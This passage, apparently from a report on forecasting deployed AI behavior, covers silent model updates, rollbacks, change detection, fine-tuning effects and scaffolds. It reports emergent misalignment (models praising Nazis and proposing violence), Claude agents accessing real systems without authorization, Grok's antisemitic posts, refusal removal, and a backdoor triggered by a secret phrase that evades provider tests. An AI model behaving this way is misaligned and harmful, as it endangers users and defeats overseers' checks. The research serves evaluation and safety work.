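| 30 days | 27,000 | 79% |
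| 90 days | 65,000 | 50% |
| 180 days | 97,000 | 25% |
| Never | 130,000 | None |

A fast partial fix also helps. If an emergency instruction added at the end of the third day stops 70% of the bad outputs, the model produces 300 on the fourth day instead of 1,000.

An evaluator who had forecast 10 bad outputs a day would have expected 300 in the first 30 days. If the provider rolls back after four days to a version that actually produces 10 a day, the total is about 4,260, or 14 times the forecast. Without a rollback, it is about 27,000, or 89 times the forecast. Rollback therefore limits the error in a forecast of total harm, but it doesn't correct the forecast for the new model, which was wrong by a factor of 100 in both cases.

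The calculation also treats all bad outputs as equally harmful. Suppose one in 100,000 leads to a disaster, such as an attack that disables a power grid. With 4,000 bad outputs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4%, and with 130,000 it is about 73%. If one in 1,000 leads to a disaster, the chance is 98% after only 4,000. For harms like that, a provider has to find the fault before release, because even a four-day delay would be too long.

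### What a rollback leaves in place

A provider can restore an earlier model within a day, but it can't undo what the newer one has already done. Rolling back GPT-4o doesn't restore the job of somebody who quit on its enthusiastic advice. Agents can cause such harm directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a mistake in a test environment had given the models internet access. Switching off a model stops further intrusions, but somebody still has to inspect and repair the systems it entered.

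Other developers may also have distilled a model before its withdrawal, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Withdrawing the original does not affect such a copy. According to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware, the White House acted against Fable 5 partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities this way. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the bypass.

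Attackers also remember a bypass, so it will work again if a provider withdraws a model and later restores it unchanged. This is why Anthropic needed a new filter before switching Fable 5 back on.

### Changes that nobody forecast

Providers change their models far more often than they withdraw them. In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

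GPT-4 had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. The researchers had told it to think step by step, and in March it did, with answers averaging 638 characters. In June it mostly skipped the steps and answered "No", so its answers averaged about 4 characters. It called nearly every number composite, which is right half the time when half the numbers are prime. Without the instruction, its accuracy had been only 60% in March, so most of the fall came from skipping the steps. An evaluator who had used the March results to forecast GPT-4's ability with numbers would have been wrong by June because OpenAI had changed how the model followed instructions.

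More recent models also change in ways that affect safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories and talked to ChatGPT for 20 turns. Human graders recorded how often ChatGPT encouraged the user and how often it pushed back or suggested getting help. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API, two months apart, and the balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed between the tests. They used only 14 opening messages for each condition, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

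They also found that systems with the same name behaved very differently at about the same time. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the programming interface (API). Most evaluators use the API because they can automate it, but most people use the app, which may have extra instructions and filters. A forecast based on API tests may therefore be wrong about the app from the first day.

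A few lines of instructions can change a model's behavior drastically. On the night of July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated code that feeds instructions to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The update accidentally restored old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The faulty code ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Engineers removed instructions one at a time and traced the behavior to three of them, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions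 for the chatbot's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa.

Removing the old instructions did not remove all their effects, because some had spread to the web, where xAI couldn't roll them back. During the incident, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a popular joke online. A week later, xAI had to change the instructions for its new model, Grok 4, because when people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the joke and repeated it. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation.

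Providers sometimes change a model's behavior by accident. In August and September 2025, faults in the software that runs Anthropic's models made some answers worse. According to the status report that Willison (2025) quotes, one fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and a larger share from August 29. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. One of the problems also affected Claude Opus 3, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic took a month to fix the first fault even though it had full control of its models.

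Fable 5 changed repeatedly during its first two months, mostly because Anthropic changed the safeguards around it.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released the model with hidden safeguards against its use in building advanced language models | Deliberately weaker help, without notice, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic |
| From June 11 | Announced that it would make those safeguards visible | An open switch to Opus 4.8 |
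| June 12 | Withdrew the model | No answers |
| July 1 | Restored it with the new cybersecurity filter | More refusals of harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | Retrained the biology filter | About 85% fewer biology requests going to a weaker model |

The hidden safeguards were a particular problem for evaluators. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the methods, which included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. An outsider testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have received weakened answers, mistaken them for the model's best, and forecast too little danger. Two days after the launch, Willison reported that Anthropic had apologized following an outcry and said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could release them sooner and with fewer false alarms.

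Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent weeks refining the filter to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. The August update helped people with medical questions, but it left a June forecast of how often the filter would divert biology questions nearly seven times too high. An evaluator could have expected the rate to fall somewhat, since Anthropic wanted the filter to be less strict, but could hardly have known by how much or when.

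### Detecting a changed model

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that the provider hasn't announced. Some providers report the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. However, of the services its researchers could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace, only 23% reported these probabilities.

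*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes to a model using only its text output. The method searches for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two first words. A tiny change to the model can make one of those words much more common, which a monitor can detect by repeating the prompts. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text output, which makes regular checks affordable.

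A tester can check an open-weight model running on somebody else's servers by comparing the service with a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks where the service's answers rank among answers from the tester's own copy. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The method can detect a host that has compressed the model to save money or fine-tuned it to be harmful. Because the test questions resemble ordinary use, it can also catch a host that tries to spot tests and answer them with the genuine model.

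A dishonest host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest hosts use different settings and instructions, so their answers may also differ from the developer's. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two cases by looking at individual answers. Different settings tend to shift all the answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write.

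These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for a particular forecast. One step of fine-tuning, for example, may have no effect on refusals. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat the original test, and small changes in rare behavior are hard to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a misbehavior rate that appears to rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. By a standard statistical calculation, an evaluator would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

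Kaplan's remedy begins with testing the same model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. Kaplan also trained small open models on different proportions of harmful medical advice to find out how large a change must be for the test to detect it. One of these models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Providers sometimes shorten a model's reasoning to save time and money. Doing so after an update may expose a fault that the evaluator's test could not detect, so evaluators should test with reasoning both on and off.

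### Fixed versions and frozen weights

The simplest protection against a provider's changes is to keep using a version that doesn't change. Many providers offer version pinning, which lets customers request an exact version of a model, often identified by date, instead of using a general name that always points to the latest version. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI still offered the March version in June.

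Pinning helps because an evaluator no longer has to forecast updates. Suppose a provider changes a model 12 times in three months, and each change has an independent 10% chance of pushing the refusal rate outside the forecast range. The chance that no change does so is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If the provider tests every change and stops four out of five harmful ones, the risk per change falls to 2% and the forecast has a 78% chance of still holding. A provider that uses its control carefully can therefore make an updated service fairly predictable. If the version never changes, updates pose no risk to the forecast, although people may still start asking for different things.

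The date in a version's name doesn't guarantee that everything stays fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it always leads to the same configuration, meaning the weights, instructions, filters, settings and the machines that run them. In symbols, a name i is stable over a set of circumstances C, such as a period or a group of countries, if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where r(i; c) is the configuration that somebody reaches by using the name in circumstances c, and s is one fixed configuration. During the last week of April 2025, the name GPT-4o led to at least three configurations: the previous version, the update, and the update with the emergency instructions. A statement such as "GPT-4o rarely flatters people" could be true of the first and false of the second.

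Ristea and Mavroudis tested how stable model names are in practice, using a code that OpenAI attaches to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. No name was stable enough by their standard, even those with fixed dates. A new code doesn't prove that the model's behavior has changed, because OpenAI may have changed only some hardware or software. But an evaluator who sees a new code can't rule out a change in behavior without testing again.

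They suggest that providers could use secure hardware to prove which configuration is running, or that outsiders could identify it from its behavior, with methods like those above. Hardware proofs need the provider's cooperation, and a provider that knows how outsiders test could tune a new configuration to give the old answers. Providers could also publish a dated list of every change, which would help with forecasts even if customers keep receiving updates. A forecast might not need revising after changes of a kind that somebody has tested and approved in advance.

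Open weights solve part of the problem, since anyone can check a file's fingerprint to see whether the model has changed. A developer can still release a new model under an old name, but it can't alter a copy on someone else's disk or switch that copy off on a government's orders, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A hospital that runs its own copy with fixed software and instructions can rely on an evaluator's test as long as its staff use the model in much the same way.

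Such a copy is predictable because it changes only when the hospital chooses to install an update. This protects the hospital from bad updates, but it also leaves the model's faults in place until the hospital installs a repair. If OpenAI had published the weights of its April 25 update, people could still be running the sycophantic GPT-4o today, and evaluators could measure how sycophantic it is.

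## Fine-tuning by others after release

A hospital that doesn't modify its downloaded model can keep relying on an evaluator's test. Suppose the hospital instead trains the model further on a few thousand of its own questions and answers, so that the model writes like its doctors. Nothing in the training guarantees that only the writing will change, though the staff would expect that.

Fine-tuning starts from a set of requests uᵢ with the desired answers aᵢ. It looks for a change Δw to the weights w that makes those answers as probable as possible:

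minimize −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; w + Δw) over Δw

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the new examples, with no term for refusals, honesty or anything else the evaluator tested. Since the model uses the same weights for every request, a change that improves its answers on the new examples can also alter its answers on subjects absent from the new data.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and several colleagues found an extreme case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It also suggested violence as a way to make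 quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, it was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% is the fairer estimate because nobody had chosen those questions for their results.

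The team also ran two controls. One model learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect depended on whether the answers looked like those of someone harming an unsuspecting user.

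Fine-tuning a model on bad advice causes misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set produced more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to get money fast, it proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

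To test how general the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both of their training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found lower alignment in all four of the large models it tested. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with other training data in which a model with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time,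 so size isn't the whole explanation.

The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. To forecast how derivatives of a model will behave, an evaluator therefore needs to know what data other people will use and how long they will train, but can usually only guess at both.

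Even an accurate overall rate of misbehavior doesn't show which kinds to expect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

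### Why the change spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million recurring patterns, called features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehavior.

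Fine-tuning a model on insecure code may change its other behavior because the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, when it first trained on huge amounts of text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over sabotaged code without a warning. One way fine-tuning can make insecure answers more probable is therefore to make the model act more like a villain, which also makes the villain's other habits more probable.

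Two later papers support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes internal patterns that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

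Researchers still dispute the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe two rival explanations, one based on the intentions the data imply and the other on the training process. They point out that researchers have supported each with different models and data, so nobody can yet compare the two fairly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that some internal signs reported in earlier work did not consistently track misaligned behavior.

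Forecasters can make some use of this research without knowing which explanation is right. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning and used it to partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed every ordinary test for misalignment. Anyone who has a fine-tuned model's weights could look for the same warning sign.

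### Repairs that hide the problem

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on equally many examples of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

Rao and colleagues got an even quicker recovery, with only forty good examples, in a smaller model they had trained on risky financial advice. The model then seemed to resist further training on bad examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

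Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem for evaluators. They tried several ways of preventing or repairing the misalignment, then tested the models with ordinary questions and with questions containing a cue from the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue might be a request to format the answer as Python text.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
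|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% on a question about being bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

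The last row concerns one of Betley's original controls, which had looked harmless because nobody had tested it with the right cue, though GPT-4o trained on the same data hardly reacted to that cue. The fourth row is more reassuring, because a long repair removed nearly all the misbehavior even when the cue was present.

An evaluator who tested the model in the first row with ordinary questions would forecast almost no misaligned answers. But a software company that puts every request into a coding template could get misaligned answers to more than a fifth of similar questions. To choose the right test, the evaluator needs to know what was in the training data, and people who publish derivative models often don't disclose it.

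### Harmless data and weaker refusals

A model can lose its refusals even when, unlike in these experiments, nothing is wrong with the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had trained on it once, a grader gave the worst possible score to the model's replies to 32% of harmful instructions. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of proper refusals to the data lowered that share only to about 20%.

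Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on harmless data, in 138 runs. In 84 of those runs, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the 138 runs used a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the weights on 1,600 examples. The table covers those low-compute runs for seven of the models, with 21 runs for each dataset.

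| Dataset | Contents | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% afterward, depending on which of the three sets of instructions it was trained on. A forecast of 99 refusals in 100 would have been about right for the original model but badly wrong for the fine-tuned versions, even though nobody had tried to remove the refusals. Knowing the dataset helps, because training on exam questions would be less risky for the hospital in the earlier example than training on general instructions. But the three runs in which math problems weakened refusals all used one model,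 OLMo-2-13B, and nothing about math problems would have led anyone to expect that.

The results of fine-tuning also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random choices made during training. The three results typically differed by 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. An evaluator who knew which model and data a customer would use could still mispredict the result by that much.

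The fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple formula that separated the two kinds of request based on the model's internal activity. The same formula worked just as well on the fine-tuned versions at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, just before the model begins its answer. There, the internal activity for harmful requests was more like that for harmless ones, and the greater the similarity, the more often the model complied. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning disrupts the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it. That would also explain why refusals are fairly easy to restore.

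Cao and colleagues chose the datasets, so the share of real derivatives with weaker refusals may differ from the 61% (84 of 138) they found. But fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of all downloads in the data that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) collected from Hugging Face, so many people may unknowingly be running models with weaker refusals than the original developer reported.

### Models without safeguards

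Other people remove refusals on purpose and publish the result. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as stripped of their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

Other counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched for keywords in several languages, checked everything published by known producers, and used an AI model to sort the results. It found 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards, but 8,164 were compressed copies and only 3,471 were original uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. That is under 2%, but they averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. The number of users must be much smaller, since one person or program can download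 a model many times.

In a comparison published in July 2026, testers asked 27 models for help with terrorism, making each request once and not trying to get around refusals. Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The other models also often failed to refuse. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the danger but gave the help anyway. The harm done by removing a model's safeguards therefore depends partly on how well they worked before.

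In early October, Hugging Face removed a model advertised for cyberattacks from its site. According to Stokel-Walker, the person who had offered it still offered other models without safeguards there in November. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to produce malicious code, but a model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily designed for that. A takedown makes such models harder to find, which may deter casual users, but an evaluator has little reason to predict from it that they will disappear.

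### Refusals and capabilities

Some forecasts about a model remain accurate after someone removes its safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports two tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Anthropic published in September 2026. In one, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In the other, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. A forecast that GLM-5.3 would refuse such requests is wrong for that version. But a forecast that it can attack known browser flaws in about 12% of attempts should still be roughly right, because removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything about browsers.

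Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and the capability forecast will then be somewhat too high. Qi and colleagues saw no damage in their experiments, and their models without refusals did slightly better on a few tasks.

Further training can also make a model more capable than originally forecast, by an amount that depends on the modifier's data and computing power. A few thousand ordinary examples can weaken refusals because the model can already produce the answers. Adding a skill the model lacks requires good examples of that skill, and few people have examples of an unpublished method of attack. A capability forecast for modified versions should therefore state what resources it assumes, such as public data and $100,000 of computing time.

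Developers can estimate how fine-tuning by others might change a model by fine-tuning it themselves before release. Some also try to train models that resist harmful changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* called technical protections for open-weight models immature.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model can intervene before, during and after the training. Qi and colleagues tested several such interventions in 2023, and providers have probably changed theirs since.

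The provider can screen the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its screening stopped none of them. Better screening was already possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst possible score when the researchers used it as a grader. But another set, of only ten examples, contained nothing openly harmful and got past every screen they tried, including GPT-4. Training on it still removed most of the model's refusals. Insecure code is also hard to screen out because it looks much like other code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code through OpenAI's service for their 2026 paper.

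A provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1.8% of the test instructions. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised this to 91.8%, and mixing in 100 safety examples limited it to 23.0%. Even with the safety examples, a forecast based on the original model would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 13.

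Finally, the provider can test each derivative before the customer uses it. This should catch most accidental damage, but a customer who expects the test can train the model to pass it. Qi and colleagues made a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test instructions, but to 63.3% when the instructions included a secret phrase.

If all these measures fail, the provider can still filter the fine-tuned model's answers and can also withdraw the model. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 40%, and the filter stops 95% of harmful answers. Users then get harmful answers to only 2% of such requests, so a forecast of 1% is still nearly right for the hosted service, though badly wrong for the model without the filter.

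A drawback of this protection is that honest customers have to let the provider inspect their data. A hospital might choose downloaded weights so that no other company sees its records.

### Testing the version in use

People who favor open weights can reply that most derivatives are harmless and that users can test them. The first point is probably right. Even a model without refusals has legitimate uses, such as security research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine." These models run on people's own computers, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes, so nobody can say how many people use them for harm.

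The second point is a good answer for anyone who wants a safe model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren, and argue that it should do its own safety work rather than rely on the original developer's. The company could test its fine-tuned model on 300 harmful requests before launch. If the model still complies with 1% of them, it will give about three harmful answers, and if fine-tuning has raised the rate to 15%, it will give about 45. This test would take an afternoon and reveal most of the damage that Cao and colleagues found. It would be much less likely to reveal misbehavior triggered by a particular cue, although a company that knows its own training data has a better chance of guessing the cue than an outside evaluator does.

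The company tests the exact weights it will run, so its newer forecast replaces the developer's, and the developer doesn't need to control the copy. But this testing protects people only from derivatives whose owners want the models to refuse harmful requests.

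## Scaffolds, tools and computing time around unchanged weights

A company that tests its fine-tuned tutor before launch tests the right weights, but in only one scaffold. If it later gives the tutor a web browser and a memory of each pupil, the weights still have the same fingerprint, but the tutor can now repeat what it reads on websites and act on notes from earlier lessons, and nobody has tested it doing either. Customers of a hosted model can make the same kind of change without access to the weights, because they usually write their own scaffolds.

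### What a scaffold adds

Tools let a model look things up and take actions, and they also make up for its weaknesses. A model may get some digits wrong when it writes out the product of two long numbers, but if the scaffold can run code, the model only has to write a one-line program.

Memory helps with long jobs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold replaces older text with a summary or saves notes to a file. But saved notes can make an agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks led agents to carry out more harmful tasks.

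A scaffold can also have the model try a task many times. This makes at least one success more likely, but it is useful only if something can identify a successful attempt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a second model rated 100 candidate answers to each math problem and submitted the one it rated highest. A model with 6 billion weights and this help outperformed a model with 175 billion weights without it.

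Some scaffolds run several copies of a model with different instructions, so that one copy plans, another does the work and a third checks it. Each copy may receive only part of the task, and a copy given only a harmless-looking part has no reason to refuse.

Finally, a scaffold sets how long the model may work. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. An agent allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2 million can try more approaches if its first ones fail.

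### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers tested these enhancements on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted them into a common unit, the amount of computation used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is

CEG = C′ / C

where C is the computation that went into training the model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement.

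One example is LATS, a scaffold that generates many possible solutions, evaluates them and revises them. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Training GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5, so on this test LATS improved performance more than a roughly tenfold increase in training computation did. LATS also made each answer cost about 80 times as much to compute, but for someone who needs only a few good answers, that cost is trivial compared with the estimated $50 million cost of training GPT-4.

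Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Some of the enhancements surveyed involved fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are rough because they come from other people's experiments, and a high gain on a test may only mean that extra training hardly improves scores on that test. The measure also doesn't work for many agents. If no model can do a task without a scaffold, there is no C′ to estimate, and evaluators have to compare scaffolds directly.

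Early comparisons on software tasks found large effects. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an interface that let a model move around a codebase, edit files and run tests. Using this interface, the model solved 12.5% of the problems in a benchmark of real software faults, far more than earlier systems in which the model couldn't interact with the code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a later version of that benchmark when researchers made little effort to improve its performance, and 62.2% when they made more.

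METR (2024) got a smaller improvement from one version of GPT-4 on a mixed set of tasks. Better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's training had earlier raised it from 5% to 30%. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

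### More computing time

Later measurements suggest that letting a model work longer can greatly increase what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon on cyber tasks, meaning how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes it at an 80% success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. In one exercise, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only up to 2.5 million tokens would have forecast that none of the models could complete it.

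Evaluators can partly correct for a small token budget. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model solves 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 35% with 5 million, an evaluator could therefore forecast about 52% with 50 million. This trend has to flatten eventually, since the success rate can't exceed 100%, and the evaluator may not know at what budget that will happen.

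On some tests, the curve of scores against inference compute is flat almost from the start. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with larger compute budgets than evaluators normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
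| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets, but on HealthBench even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

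Letting a model submit more than one answer improved its results on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement was 25 points when the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. In most real work nobody supplies such feedback, but an attacker often gets it because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails.

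McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large amounts of computing time. An evaluator who estimates a new model's gain from its predecessor's may therefore underestimate it.

### The choice of scaffold

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters when the model and the task stay the same. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, which required searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop, one made a plan before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only about 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models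 would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions. Some of the difference may have come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead.

METR (2026) found hardly any difference between its own fairly simple scaffolds and two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Both products are mostly for people who check in on the agent as it works, whereas the agent works alone on METR's tasks.

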